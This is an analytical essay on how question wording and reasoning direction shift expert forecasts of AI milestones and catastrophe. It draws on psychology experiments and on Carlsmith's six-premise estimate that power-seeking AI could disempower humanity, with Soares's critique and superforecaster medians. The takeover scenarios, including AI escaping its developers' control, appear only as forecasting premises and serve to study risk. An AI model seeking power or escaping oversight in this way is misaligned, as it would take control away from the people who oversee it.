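Supplying the year could increase estimates of an unlikely catastrophe, even though it lowers estimates of HLMI, because of partition dependence and the limits of the probability scale. Someone who believes that extinction has a 2% chance of happening by 2050 can err upwards much further than downwards, and moving towards an even split between "yes" and "no" would raise her answer a great deal. The AI surveys have not tested this, but it is a good reason not to assume that the HLMI effect applies to catastrophe.

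### How long a job takes, or how much gets done

The closest experiments outside AI are about planning work. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik (2010), in *The Effects of Request Formats on Judgment-based Effort Estimation*, gave 54 professionals at a web-development company a description of a software project. One group estimated how many hours the whole project would take. The second group first estimated how many of the listed features the company could deliver in 30 hours, and then how many hours the remaining features would need. The median total was 220 hours in the first group and 85 hours in the second.

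The 85-hour figure was probably much too low. Jørgensen had previously collected estimates for nearly the same project from 46 outsourcing companies doing ordinary paid estimation work, and their median was 190 hours. A repeat with different professionals produced medians of 200 and 120 hours, a difference in the same direction that could easily have been chance (p = 0.19).

Asking how much work fits into 30 hours is like asking how likely HLMI is within 20 years, because both questions fix the time and have people estimate what will happen within it. But fixing the time made software professionals expect to finish sooner and AI researchers expect HLMI later, so it does not always make people more pessimistic.

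The length of the period seems to matter. In another experiment, students estimated how long they would need to read a 42-page textbook chapter. Those who first considered how much they could read in 2 hours gave lower estimates than those who first considered 5 hours. The 5-hour group's estimates were about the same as those of students who estimated the time directly.

Another group of students estimated how long a friend would need to copy 24 pages by hand. The median was 270 minutes among those first asked how much the friend could copy in half an hour, and 420 minutes among those first asked about two hours. The typical student thought the friend could copy 4 pages in half an hour but only 8 in two hours, so students seemed to overestimate how much work fits in a short period. Jørgensen and Halkjelsvik think some form of anchoring is the most likely cause. The shortest horizon in ESPAI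 was 10 years, which is long for researchers who expect HLMI in 20. A survey with horizons of one or two years might therefore find a smaller gap, or even a reversed one, but that is a guess based on reading and copying tasks.

*To Read Two Pages, I Need 5 Minutes* (Halkjelsvik, Jørgensen and Teigen, 2011) offers a broader explanation that fits the AI answers better. When people estimate how long work will take, they tend to expect to work faster on large tasks than on small ones. When they estimate how much they can do in a given time, they tend to expect to work faster over short periods than over long ones. Both results would follow if people underestimate large amounts of time or work relative to small ones.

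In forecasting, this would mean that people understate long waits when they answer in years and understate high probabilities when they answer in percentages. Both errors would make the researchers who gave years look more optimistic. The gap between the groups should be small for near events and larger for distant ones, and the 2016 answers about occupations roughly fit that pattern. The groups agreed about truck driving 10 years ahead but were far apart on AI research 50 years ahead.

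This is probably the best of these explanations for the earlier HLMI dates. But a probability isn't an amount of work, so the step from one to the other needs its own experiment. The HLMI answers also differed by a factor of two already at the 10% mark, where both the waits and the probabilities are small and there should be little to shrink.

### Whether earlier research had found the effect

Psychologists compared these two ways of asking long before the AI surveys. Van Lenthe (1993) sorted methods by whether they ask people for probabilities or for values. In their paper on the 2016 survey, Grace and colleagues write that earlier forecasting research had found differences between the two versions, citing two studies that the psychologist Thomas Wallsten worked on. Yet AI Impacts, which ran the survey, has said that it had not seen this bias elsewhere.

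The two statements are compatible if "this bias" means something narrower than any difference between the answers to the two versions. AI Impacts was describing a tendency to expect *events* later when the question supplies the year. Much of the psychological research instead measures how wide people's ranges are and how often they contain the truth, for quantities such as populations and temperatures. A reader of that earlier research would have expected the two versions to imply different levels of uncertainty, but would have had little reason to expect the estimated time until HLMI to double.

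Grace and colleagues also concluded that the literature did not clearly show which version is more accurate, so they averaged the two. The position has not changed much since.

### Accuracy outside AI

*A Comparison of Two Probability Encoding Methods* (Abbas, Budescu and colleagues, 2008) compared fixed-probability and fixed-value questions using a probability wheel, a disc on which the size of a coloured sector represents a probability. Participants either looked for the value of an uncertain quantity that matched a fixed wheel or worked out the probability of a fixed value.

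Participants did slightly but consistently better with fixed values. Their estimates were more accurate and more precise, and they less often broke the rule that a cumulative probability can't fall. Most participants also preferred this version, and they finished it slightly faster.

The findings of Abbas and colleagues contradict those of Allan Murphy and Robert Winkler, who studied temperature forecasts in 1974. Dong, Liao and colleagues (2022) note this contradiction in *Expert Elicitation and Data Noise Learning for Material Flow Analysis*, for which they reviewed the methods before interviewing eight experts about the flow of steel through the American economy. They consider it unclear which method better captures what people believe, but they recommend fixed intervals where possible, mainly because people find them easier.

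Software projects are a more realistic test, because the estimates were part of people's normal work and the outcomes are known. In *Realism in Assessment of Effort Estimation Uncertainty* (Jørgensen, 2004), two Norwegian companies randomly assigned one version of the question to each of 70 projects. For 47 projects, the estimators gave a minimum and a maximum between which they were 90% sure the actual effort would fall. For the other 23, they gave the probability that the project would take more than half the effort in their best estimate, and the probability that it would take less than double.

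Estimators' own ranges contained the actual effort 74% of the time, well short of 90%. When the question supplied the limits, the estimators were 88% confident on average and right 87% of the time. Jørgensen suggests that fixed limits make it easier to use experience. A manager who remembers that about one project in ten overran by more than 50% can report that figure directly, but would need some awkward arithmetic to turn it into a 90% maximum.

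Supplying the limits made people's overall confidence more realistic, but it didn't make them better at telling risky projects from safe ones. Estimators in both conditions also started from a best estimate of the effort, so the study can't show whether asking for a value makes the central estimate too low. It supports the view that people are too confident in ranges they produce themselves, but it doesn't explain the HLMI gap at even odds.

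The best evidence for fixed probabilities comes from *The Psychometric Properties of Probability and Quantile Forecasts* (Zhu, Petrov and colleagues, 2024), which recruited 1,147 people to forecast quantities such as the exchange rate between the dollar and the rouble. People's accuracy in the first survey predicted their accuracy in the fifth fairly well when they gave values for fixed probabilities (a correlation of 0.58), but much less well when they assigned probabilities to fixed ranges (0.26).

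Asking for values may therefore be the better way to identify good forecasters. But a forecaster can be consistent without being accurate, for example by always giving dates ten years too early. Zhu and colleagues also scored the two versions by different rules, so their results can't show which produced forecasts closer to the truth. Some participants who gave values were clearly confused and entered numbers that fell as the percentages rose.

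### What resolved AI milestones can show

In the 2023 ESPAI, the combined forecast gave even odds of AI solving a long-standing mathematical problem, such as a Millennium Prize problem, within 27 years. Less than three years later, in September 2026, OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, a Millennium Prize problem, as Live Science (2026) reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* The 2016 respondents were further off. They estimated that AI would take about 34 years to match the best students in the Putnam mathematics competition and about 43 years to routinely prove theorems worthy of top journals, but AI systems were doing both by 2026.

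These forecasts combine answers to both versions of the question, and both groups may have predicted dates that were far too late. If the researchers who were asked for years gave earlier dates, as they did for HLMI, they were less wrong. That would not show that asking for years is the better method.

Suppose that one group forecasts 10 years for each of twenty milestones, another forecasts 20 years, and a leap in AI then brings all twenty after 6 years. The first group is closer on every milestone. But all twenty results come from one surprise, and a group that always gives earlier dates will be closer whenever AI advances much faster than expected. Arbitrarily dividing the 20-year forecasts by three would have produced more accurate forecasts than either group's.

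HLMI itself would be a lenient test for the same reason. The 2023 forecasts put a 50% chance of HLMI 17 and 34 years away, and the earlier date came from the researchers who gave years. Their forecast would still be the closer one if HLMI took about 25 years to arrive, eight years longer than they expected.

Looking only at milestones that have already happened makes the comparison even less fair, because by 2026 a task that the 2016 respondents had put 34 years away could only have happened early. It is better to start with tasks whose forecast dates have passed. The combined 2016 forecasts put 20 of the 32 narrow tasks within ten years, and some of those were late. Respondents gave even odds that AI would beat the best human players at new levels of Angry Birds within 3 years, that a robot would fold laundry as well and as fast as a shop employee within about 6, and that one would assemble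 any Lego set within about 8, but none of these had been done by its forecast date.

The Lego task was one of the few for which researchers who gave probabilities expected an earlier date than those who gave years. Its delay favours asking for years, but only because that version happened to produce the later date. Two of the three late tasks need a robot, whereas the big surprises were in mathematics, so the choice of milestones could make either direction look better.

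More recent forecasts have also been too low in some cases and too high in others. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, helped score the predictions that 421 people made about AI in 2025. The median forecast for the top score on Cybench, a set of cybersecurity tasks, was 62%, and the result was 82%. For SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems, the forecast was 88% and the result was 81%. The combined revenue of three leading AI companies was almost double the forecast.

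These forecasters were unusually optimistic about the pace of AI, since half of them expected HLMI by 2030. Whether AI counts as arriving "early" depends partly on whose forecasts it is compared with. All the questions set the date in advance, so they can't be used to compare question directions.

### A fairer test

The 2016 ESPAI data would allow a better comparison. Researchers who gave probabilities estimated the chance that machines could do each task within 10 years, a deadline that fell in mid-2026. For researchers who gave years, the curves fitted to their answers provide a probability for the same date. Independent judges who hadn't seen the forecasts could decide which of the 32 tasks machines could do by then. Each group's score on a task would be the squared difference between its probability and the outcome (1 if machines could do the task, 0 if they couldn't), so lower scores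 would be better.

A single judgement about telephone banking could change the scores a lot. Researchers who gave years put the chance that machines would manage it at 90%, and those who gave probabilities put it at 40%. If the judges decide that machines managed it, the first group scores 0.01 and the second 0.36. If they decide otherwise, the scores are 0.81 and 0.16. Sensible judges could disagree, because the task requires machines to provide the service "without annoying customers more than humans".

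Nobody appears to have published this comparison. Even if one question proved clearly more accurate, that result would rest on 32 tasks from one field in one unusual decade, when progress in language models drove many of the outcomes at once. To separate the effect of the question from that of the decade, a survey team would have to randomise the question's direction for milestones in several unrelated fields, preferably including some where progress turns out to be slow. It would also have to score every milestone on dates chosen in advance, whether or not the milestone had been reached. Scoring each milestone on several dates could show whether people who give years are overconfident, too early, or both.

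## Reasoning forward from the present or backward from the outcome: the experiments

A forecaster estimating the chance of an AI catastrophe by 2050 can reason forward by asking what AI companies will build next, how governments will respond and whether any of it ends in disaster. She can also reason backward by supposing that it is 2050 and the catastrophe has happened, then asking how it happened. Both methods should give her the same probability.

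Experiments on other subjects suggest that the direction of reasoning might affect estimates of AI catastrophe. People who imagine or explain an outcome usually judge it more likely afterwards, so reasoning backward from a catastrophe would probably raise estimates of it. But people who plan a task backward expect to finish it later than people who plan it forward, and experienced business planners did not judge scenarios more likely when they read them as past events. None of these experiments asked AI researchers about catastrophe, and most changed more than the direction of reasoning.

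### What a backward question asks people to do

The question "It is 2050 and the catastrophe has happened; how?" names one outcome, treats it as certain, asks for its causes and starts from the end. These features don't have to occur together. Someone can picture a catastrophe without thinking about its causes, or take it as certain and still reason forward from today, describing each step towards it.

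Backcasting, by contrast, starts from an outcome that people want and works backward to the actions needed to reach it (Panda, 2024, *Thought Experiments in Design Fiction for Visualization*). A city might backcast from a carbon-free transport system in 2050 to decide what to build now. The exercise produces a plan rather than an estimate of how likely the outcome is, and the planners don't need to think they will succeed.

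Working backward can save effort. *Why people predict backward or forward* models both strategies and finds that working backward takes fewer predictions when there are more possible later events than earlier ones. The future of AI seems to branch in this way, so a forecaster who starts from a catastrophe doesn't have to follow the many paths that end harmlessly. But she does need to consider those paths when estimating how likely the catastrophe is.

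Let C be the catastrophe and R one route to it, such as an AI system escaping its developers' control. Reasoning backward, she estimates P(R given C), the chance that a catastrophe, if it happened, came by that route. Reasoning forward, she estimates P(R), the chance of an escape, and P(C given R), the chance that an escape leads to catastrophe. These are related by

P(C) × P(R given C) = P(R) × P(C given R).

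Suppose she thinks that 40% of catastrophes would involve an escape, and that an escape has a 10% chance of happening and a 20% chance of leading to catastrophe if it does. Multiplying the last two gives 2%, so her overall risk must be 0.02 / 0.40, or 5%. The 40% alone is compatible with almost any overall risk. Someone reasoning backward can mistake "this is probably how it would happen" for "this will probably happen".

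### Imagining and explaining an outcome

Before the 1976 American presidential election, the psychologist John Carroll had some people imagine Jimmy Carter winning and others imagine Gerald Ford winning. He reported in 1978 that people who had imagined a candidate winning gave him better chances than people who had imagined his opponent winning, though neither group had learned anything new about the election.

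Believing that an outcome has happened has a similar effect. In *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (2003, reprinted from 1975), Fischhoff found that people who were told how events had turned out judged that outcome to have been more likely all along, even when the report was false. Carroll's experiment is the closer parallel, though, because a forecaster who supposes a catastrophe knows that it hasn't happened.

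The psychologist Derek Koehler reviewed this research in 1991 and proposed a reason for the effect. To explain an outcome, a person has to treat it as true for a while. While she does, she sees the problem in a way that fits the outcome, reads ambiguous evidence in its favour and looks less hard for alternatives. When she then estimates how likely the outcome is, she doesn't fully return to her earlier view.

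If Koehler is right, the effect should weaken when people explain more than one outcome. Edward Hirt and Keith Markman found in 1995 that it does, as long as the second outcome is plausible, even if it isn't the opposite of the first. So an expert who explains a catastrophe and then explains how humanity reached 2050 safely may give an estimate close to her original one.

Imagining an outcome can also make it seem *less* likely if people struggle to picture it. In 1985, Steven Sherman and colleagues asked students to imagine catching a disease. Doing so made the disease seem more likely when the symptoms were familiar, such as headaches and aching muscles, but less likely when they were hard to picture, such as an inflamed liver. Some AI researchers can readily describe a route to extinction, while others find every version far-fetched, so the same backward question could move their estimates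 further apart.

### Detailed stories that seem likelier than their parts

Backward reasoning also tends to produce a specific story, and specific stories can seem more likely than they are. Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all, because each happens whenever both do. Judging the combination more likely is called the conjunction fallacy.

In a 1983 paper, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman reported an experiment they ran in 1982 with 115 people at a forecasting congress, most of them professional analysts. One group estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations in 1983. The other estimated the probability of both a Soviet invasion of Poland and a complete suspension of relations. The geometric mean of the estimates was 0.14% for the suspension alone and 0.47% for the combination,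 which cannot be more probable than the suspension alone. Another of their experiments found the same pattern for a disaster. People gave an average of 2.2% for a flood somewhere in North America that drowned more than 1,000 people, and 3.1% for such a flood caused by an earthquake in California.

These results are especially relevant to catastrophe because professional forecasters were judging a rare and serious event, and the added detail more than tripled their estimate. But the results don't show which estimate was more accurate. The analysts who saw only the suspension may have given too low a figure because they didn't think of an invasion. A story about how AI might cause extinction could likewise correct an oversight or make an unlikely path too persuasive. Tversky and Kahneman also supplied the story, whereas someone reasoning backward has to invent it and may notice its weak points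 in the process.

### Looking back on something that hasn't happened

Researchers have also tested whether it helps to describe a future event as if it had already happened, which is called prospective hindsight. In a 1973 experiment by Alex Bavelas, some people wrote the itinerary of an imaginary six-week European trip that a professor *will take*, and others wrote the itinerary of one that he *took*. The people who wrote about a past trip gave more detail.

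Kane, Van Boven and McGraw (2012), in *Prototypical prospection*, suggest that such differences arise partly because people tend to imagine a future event as a typical example of its kind, while real history constrains how they picture a past one. Bavelas's professor had no real history, though, so just writing in the past tense may encourage people to add specific details.

The best-known figure in this research is 30%. The psychologist Gary Klein wrote in 2007 that prospective hindsight "increases the ability to correctly identify reasons for future outcomes by 30%", citing a 1989 paper by Deborah Mitchell, Jay Russo and Nancy Pennington. Collins points out in *The premortem* that this misdescribes the result. People who imagined that an event had certainly occurred gave about 30% more reasons for it than people who considered that it might occur. Mitchell, Russo and Pennington did not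 assess whether the reasons were any good, so their experiment does not support the word "correctly".

The extra reasons in this comparison could have come from placing the event in the past or from treating it as certain. The two are easy to confuse because a past event is normally also certain. Comparing "it happened" with "it will definitely happen" could separate them, since this changes the time but not the certainty.

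*Creativity in Strategic Planning* (Rollier and Turner, 1992) came fairly close to this comparison. Its 64 participants, who had an average of 20 years of business experience, each wrote strategic plans for two small technology companies. For one company, they read scenarios about how its industry would develop. For the other, they read scenarios in the past tense, imagined looking back from a later year and reconstructed the strategies that had made the company successful. They wrote an average of 15.0 planning statements looking back, 11% more than the 13.5 they wrote looking forward. Since both sets of scenarios described developments quite definitely, the smaller gain may mean that certainty contributes much of the 30%, but the tasks were so different that this is only a hint.

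Two retired planning executives rated the plans on 18 questions, and their ratings showed no significant difference on any of them. This isn't strong evidence that quality stayed the same, because the two raters' scores had a correlation of only 0.35. Participants who wrote mostly in the past tense produced better-rated plans when looking back. However, Rollier and Turner picked out this group after seeing what people had written, and its members may just have been the ones who took the exercise seriously.

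The planners also rated the scenarios themselves, and did not find them more realistic or more likely when looking back. This is the most direct evidence here on whether temporal direction affects judged likelihood, and it shows no effect. However, the scenarios described ordinary business conditions, and the planners had to explain a company's success rather than the conditions they were rating.

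### Tests of the premortem

Klein's article popularised the premortem, in which a team imagines that its plan has failed and each member writes down reasons why. Like a backward question about catastrophe, a premortem has people start from a bad outcome and explain it. Most premortem experiments measure confidence that the plan will succeed, and a fall in that confidence is roughly a rise in the estimated chance of failure.

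Elizabeth Veinott, Klein and Sterling Wiggins tested the premortem in 2010 on 178 students who were evaluating a plan for a lockdown during an H1N1 flu outbreak. According to Collins, the premortem reduced confidence about twice as much as listing pros and cons or listing cons alone. When the students then suggested solutions, those who had done a premortem regained the most confidence. An expert's estimate of the chance of catastrophe might therefore depend on whether she gives it just after explaining the disaster or after thinking about how to prevent it.

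Imagining success is a useful comparison because it also involves looking back from a supposed outcome. Keysor, Wojtyna and Veinott (2020), in *Premortem*, had 53 students review a university's plan for dealing with a security breach. Some imagined that the plan had failed completely, some that it had succeeded completely, and the rest did an unrelated task. Confidence fell more in the group that imagined failure than in the other two (p = 0.024), and imagining success made no significant difference compared with the unrelated task. Perhaps the students already expected success, so picturing it added little. But with fewer than 20 people in each group, the experiment could easily have missed a moderate effect.

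*Problems with Premortems* (Gandhi, Duke and Schweitzer, 2021) reports larger tests, with 2,345 people across three preregistered studies and a pilot. Participants predicted basketball or American football results, set themselves health goals or solved anagrams. Those who imagined doing badly became less confident, especially compared with those who imagined doing well. They also blamed more of their imagined failure on things outside their control, such as bad luck, and were no more likely to act to improve their results. So a premortem can change people's estimates without improving their understanding of the causes.

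Two studies by researchers other than Klein measured more than confidence. In 2016, Gallop, Willy and Bischoff gave teams totalling 101 experienced programme managers and engineers 45 minutes to find the risks in adding a new type of fuse to a torpedo, a scenario taken from a real project. Collins reports that teams using a premortem found more risks that expert judges considered both creative and plausible than teams using ordinary brainstorming. They were also better at finding the serious risks that people had missed in the real project. This is much better support for the premortem than the 30% figure, because the judges assessed the quality of the ideas, not just their number.

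The advantage is less clear when the other method also concentrates on failure. In *Improving Planning*, Peabody (2017) compared premortems with asking people for worst-case scenarios. The two methods produced similar numbers of reasons among 72 people evaluating a plan for an engineering task, but the premortem produced more among 82 people evaluating a complex and unfamiliar plan. Much of the premortem's benefit may therefore come from thinking about failure at all, and supposing that the failure has already happened may add to this only in some cases.

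### Planning backward makes people expect to finish later

The clearest experiments on direction itself concern everyday tasks. In *Backward planning*, Wiese, Buehler and Griffin (2016) randomly assigned people to plan a task from last step to first, from first step to last, or in no specified order, then asked each person how long before the deadline they expected to finish.

| Task | Participants | Planned backward | Planned forward | No direction given |
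|---|---|---|---|---|
| Getting ready for an imaginary date | 232 students | 31 minutes | 43 minutes | 45 minutes |
| Writing an imaginary 12-page paper | 136 students | 2.3 days | 3.4 days | 3.8 days |
| Their own project, due within a month | 147 students | 2.8 days | 3.9 days | 4.0 days |
| Their own project, due within two weeks | 187 online workers | 2.6 days | 4.1 days | 3.3 days |

*Average time that people expected to have left before the deadline.*

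In all four experiments, people who planned backward expected to finish closer to the deadline than those who planned forward. The pooled effect was moderate, at about 0.39 standard deviations. People who received no instruction about direction gave much the same answers as those who planned forward, which suggests that people plan forward by default. If experts forecast AI the same way, their answers to ordinary survey questions mostly reflect forward reasoning.

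In the last experiment, Wiese and colleagues also asked when people had finished. Forward planners had expected to finish 3.9 days early and finished 2.0 days early, while backward planners had expected 2.8 and finished 2.6 days early. Wiese and colleagues conclude that backward planning removed the bias by leading people to predict later finish dates, without changing their behaviour. But by their averages, about half of the improvement came from backward planners finishing earlier than everyone else. That difference was not statistically significant, so it may be due to chance, in which case part of the apparent gain in accuracy is too. The comparison includes only the 125 people who had finished their projects, so it leaves out those whose predictions may have been worst.

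It isn't clear why the predictions changed. Wiese and colleagues think planning backward interrupts the smooth story of success people usually tell themselves and so draws attention to obstacles. Backward planners did expect more obstacles in the first two experiments, but not in the last two, where they still predicted later finishes. The pooled analysis makes the evidence on obstacles look stronger than it is. It lists almost identical effects for the first and fourth experiments on all six measures. This is probably a copying error, because several of the effects listed for the fourth experiment don't match its averages, though the effect on finishing times does.

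A simpler explanation is anchoring. Backward planners start by thinking about the deadline, and their predictions may stay close to it. They expected to start and finish later, but not to work more hours, as if they had moved the whole schedule towards the deadline. Wiese and colleagues accept that anchoring may play a part but doubt that it explains everything, since people wrote out a full plan before predicting.

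Park, Lu and Hedgcock (2017), in *Relative Effects of Forward and Backward Planning on Goal Pursuit*, found that people who planned backward had higher expectations of reaching their goals and felt less time pressure. These findings are compatible with the previous result, though they seem to contradict it, because a person can be more confident of finishing an essay and still expect to finish it later.

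### Which way an estimate of catastrophe would move

The same distinction between *whether* and *when* helps reconcile the experiments on planning with those on imagination. Wiese and colleagues asked people only how long before the deadline they would finish, and in one experiment excluded 17 people who expected to miss it, so their results can't show whether backward planning makes an outcome seem less likely. An expert who reasoned backward from an AI catastrophe could come to think it both more likely and further away. Her cumulative probability curve would be lower in the early years but level off at a higher value.

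The two explanations for backward planning also imply different effects on catastrophe estimates. If reasoning backward disrupts an overly smooth story, it should make people less optimistic, so they would predict a later date for a finished essay but a higher risk of disaster. That would agree with the premortem results. If anchoring is responsible, the year in the question matters more. "It is 2050 and the catastrophe has happened" would pull an expert expecting a catastrophe around 2035 towards a later date, and one expecting it around 2090 towards an earlier date.

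A backward question about catastrophe would probably raise the estimated risk, mainly because it makes catastrophe the outcome to explain. The order in which people think through the steps may matter much less. An expert who started from today and described a path to extinction might raise her estimate just as much, and one who worked backward from a safe and prosperous 2050 might lower it. Carroll's experiment and the premortem studies can't separate the effect of the outcome from the effect of the order, because they varied the outcome that people imagined or had them concentrate on failure.

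Most participants were students or online workers, and the results from experienced people were mixed. A detailed scenario swayed the professional analysts, and the engineers identified better risks after a premortem, but the business planners judged scenarios no more likely when looking back. Experts who have spent years thinking about AI risk have already imagined many catastrophes, so one more exercise may hardly affect them. AI researchers who have rarely considered the subject could change their estimates much more. The average effect would then depend on who takes part.

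The size of the effect is harder to predict than its direction. People planning an essay can use their memories of earlier essays, but experts have no past AI catastrophes to help them correct an inflated estimate.

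## Breaking an AI catastrophe into steps, forwards and backwards

Experts can also draw their reasoning as a diagram that splits a catastrophe into smaller events, then estimate the probability of each one. They can build the diagram forward from a starting event or backward from the catastrophe, but the direction seems to matter less than which outcome depends on a long list of conditions. Catastrophe tends to look unlikely if six things must all go wrong for it to happen, while survival tends to look unlikely if six things must all go right for humanity to survive.

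The best-known estimate of this kind comes from Joseph Carlsmith's *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021), which multiplies six probabilities to reach about 5% for a catastrophe by 2070. Critics argue that dividing the question into steps this way made the figure too low. The experiments that bear on this dispute concern ordinary subjects, such as cars that won't start, rather than catastrophe.

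### Event trees and fault trees

An event tree starts from one event and branches forward into what might follow. Suppose a hospital has a 10% chance of losing its mains electricity this year. If it does, the backup generator has a 5% chance of not starting, and if the generator starts, there is a 2% chance that its fuel runs out before the mains returns. To find the probability of any path through the tree, an analyst multiplies the probabilities along it, each on the assumption that the earlier steps have happened:

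P(path) = P(E₁) × P(E₂ given E₁) × P(E₃ given E₁ and E₂) × …

A blackout can happen in two ways. The generator doesn't start in 0.5% of cases (0.10 × 0.05), and it starts but runs out of fuel in 0.19% (0.10 × 0.95 × 0.02), for a total of 0.69%.

A fault tree starts from the failure, called the top event, and works back through its causes. An AND gate joins causes that must all occur, and an OR gate joins causes of which any one is enough. For n independent causes with probabilities p₁ to pₙ,

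AND: P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

OR: P = 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × … × (1 − pₙ)

The hospital goes dark if the mains fails AND the backup fails. The backup fails if the generator doesn't start OR the fuel runs out, and the probability of this is 1 − 0.95 × 0.98, or 6.9%. Multiplying that by the 10% probability that the mains fails gives 0.69% again.

The totals match only because both trees contain the same events. An analyst who starts from a mains failure will miss a fire in the hospital's own wiring, which could cut the power while the mains is working. An analyst who starts from the blackout can include the fire if she thinks of it, but her tree doesn't show what happens after the blackout, and it usually doesn't show the order in which things go wrong.

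Engineers have long used both kinds of tree together. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) traces the trees' first large-scale use to the Reactor Safety Study of 1975, which estimated the probability of a catastrophic accident at an American nuclear power plant.

### Carlsmith's six premises

Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, in effect followed one path through an event tree. The path concerns AI systems that outperform the best humans at tasks that bring power, such as science, strategy or persuasion. These systems also make and carry out plans, and understand what gaining power over people would achieve. He calls them APS systems, for "advanced, planning, strategically aware". He defines an existential catastrophe as an event that drastically reduces the value of the futures open to humanity. The table gives his probability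 for each premise, assuming the earlier ones are true.

| Premise, by 2070 | Probability |
|---|---|
| 1. It becomes possible and affordable to build APS systems | 65% |
| 2. There are strong incentives to build them | 80% |
| 3. It is much harder to build systems that won't seek power in unintended ways than ones that will but still look attractive to deploy | 40% |
| 4. Some deployed systems seek power and cause more than $1 trillion of damage | 65% |
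| 5. The power-seeking grows until it permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% |
| 6. This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% |

The product is 0.65 × 0.80 × 0.40 × 0.65 × 0.40 × 0.95, or about 5%.

The product rises to about 13% if every premise is ten percentage points higher, with the last capped at 100%, and falls to 1.6% if every premise is ten points lower. Two people could therefore each be within ten points of Carlsmith on every question and still differ by a factor of about eight overall. A ten-point change has the largest effect on the premises with the lowest probabilities. Adding ten points to a 40% premise raises the product by a quarter, while adding ten points to the 80% premise raises it by only an eighth.

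When Carlsmith tried low and high values for the premises, he got results from about 1% to about 40%. His central estimate also varied between 1% and 10% depending on his mood and which considerations he had in mind.

He warned that a chain like this can mislead in several ways. People find it hard to fully imagine that the earlier premises have come true, so they may treat the later ones as less connected to them than they are. If people are reluctant to give any premise a very high probability, every extra premise will lower the answer. And a catastrophe could happen even if one of the premises is false, for example if developers build APS systems out of curiosity, without strong incentives. For that last reason, he thought the true figure might be a percentage point or two higher. But he also pointed out that someone who estimates the whole risk at once can easily overlook how many things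 have to happen.

As a check, Carlsmith reduced the argument to three premises, gave them probabilities of 65%, 35% and 20%, and again got about 5%. This is weak evidence that the number of premises made no difference, because he already knew the result of the longer version and was trying to be consistent. In May 2022, he raised his overall estimate to more than 10%.

### Whether a long chain understates the risk

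Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the dangers of advanced AI, thought Carlsmith's 5% was much too low. In *Comments on Carlsmith's "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*, he argues that people who want to seem reasonably uncertain will give each step a probability somewhere near 50%. With n steps, this pushes the answer towards 1 in 2ⁿ, whatever the subject. Six steps give 1.6% and three give 12.5%. Carlsmith's estimate lies between the two.

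Carlsmith's numbers don't fit this pattern very well. The probabilities in his six-step version have a geometric mean of about 61%, and those in his three-step version have one of about 36%. A consistent person should give lower probabilities when there are fewer steps, as he did. Someone drawn to 50% would have given similar probabilities in both versions.

Soares's own numbers are better evidence for his point. He gave the premises in the three-premise version 85%, 95% and 95%, which multiply to 77%. He guessed that the six-premise version would come out lower, tried it with quick estimates, and got 69%. He is only one person, and he expected this result, but he estimated the same risk twice on the same day and his answer was eight points lower with three more premises.

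A long chain of steps can mislead mainly because one underlying cause may drive every step. In an invented example, society is equally likely to be competent or incompetent at handling new technology. Each of six things has a 90% chance of going wrong if society is incompetent and a 10% chance if it is competent. Each therefore has a 50% chance of going wrong overall, and multiplying the six chances together gives 1.6%. But the chance that all six go wrong is about 27%, because an incompetent society will often fail at all of them. Learning that the first had gone wrong should raise the estimate for the second from 50% to 82%.

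Carlsmith's probabilities were conditional, so correlation makes his answer too low only if he didn't adjust the later probabilities enough. In replies that Soares published with his own comments, Carlsmith said he had been thinking of changing premise 5 for this reason. If AI does a trillion dollars of damage in some world, people in that world may well go on to lose control completely. He was less convinced that everything was connected. For instance, how hard it is to make AI safe has no obvious link to how soon AI arrives.

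Soares also objects to making catastrophe, rather than survival, depend on a chain of conditions. Carlsmith had restated his argument in positive terms, but he only reversed each premise, so humanity was safe if any one of six things held. Soares instead suggests a chain for survival, in which humanity might need at least 20 years to prepare, a fairly easy technical problem, and a research culture that takes the problem seriously and handles it well. With illustrative probabilities of 50%, 75% and 60%, the chance of survival is 22.5%, which leaves 77.5% for catastrophe.

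Eli Lifland, a forecaster, made a similar complaint in *Eli's review of "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* He thinks the argument should be about whether humanity reaches a state in which catastrophe is extremely unlikely, and that considering only whether humanity avoids catastrophe may make estimates of the risk too low.

Carlsmith replied that humanity doesn't clearly need all three of the things Soares listed. It might survive with less than 20 years to prepare, and a mediocre research community might solve an easy problem. He also argued that dividing an outcome into steps is legitimate when it really does require several unlikely events. The chance that someone wins the lottery and is then struck by lightning during a shark attack is tiny because all three things have to happen. Soares agreed that arguments differ in this way, but still thought that survival was the outcome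 with many requirements. He has since accepted that the steps in his own argument are correlated too, because a society able to solve one of the problems is more likely to solve the others. This makes survival likelier than multiplying the separate probabilities suggests.

This last point seems right, and it means that neither chain is neutral. Comparing them is still useful, because the probabilities of catastrophe and survival must add up to 100%. A person who accepted both Carlsmith's 5% for catastrophe and the illustrative 22.5% for survival would have 72.5% left over. Some of that might be disasters that Carlsmith's argument doesn't cover, such as people misusing AI. The rest would have to come from catastrophes that happen even though one of his premises is false, survival even though one of Soares's is false, or misjudged probabilities for the steps in either chain.

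### The superforecasters' answers

Good Judgment, a forecasting company, had superforecasters estimate the same six premises. They first worked alone, then discussed their answers on a shared platform and made final updates in May 2023. Carlsmith reports the medians in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"* The table compares the running products, which are the estimated probabilities that every premise up to that point is true.

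| Premise | Superforecasters' median | Their running product | Carlsmith's running product |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. APS systems are feasible | 80% | 80% | 65% |
| 2. Strong incentives | 90% | 72% | 52% |
| 3. Safe systems are much harder to build | 58% | 42% | 21% |
| 4. More than $1 trillion of damage | 25% | 10% | 14% |
| 5. Disempowerment of humanity | 5% | 0.5% | 5.4% |
| 6. Existential catastrophe | 40% | 0.2% | 5.1% |

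Carlsmith and the superforecasters nearly agree up to the fourth premise. The superforecasters think an AI disaster costing more than a trillion dollars is about 10% likely by 2070, and Carlsmith thinks it is about 14% likely. They disagree about whether such a disaster would grow into the loss of all human power, and whether that loss would be an existential catastrophe. Carlsmith notes that the last premise is largely a question of ethics, on which good forecasters have no special authority. A single overall estimate would not have shown where they agree and disagree, which is a strong reason to use a tree even if its total is unreliable.

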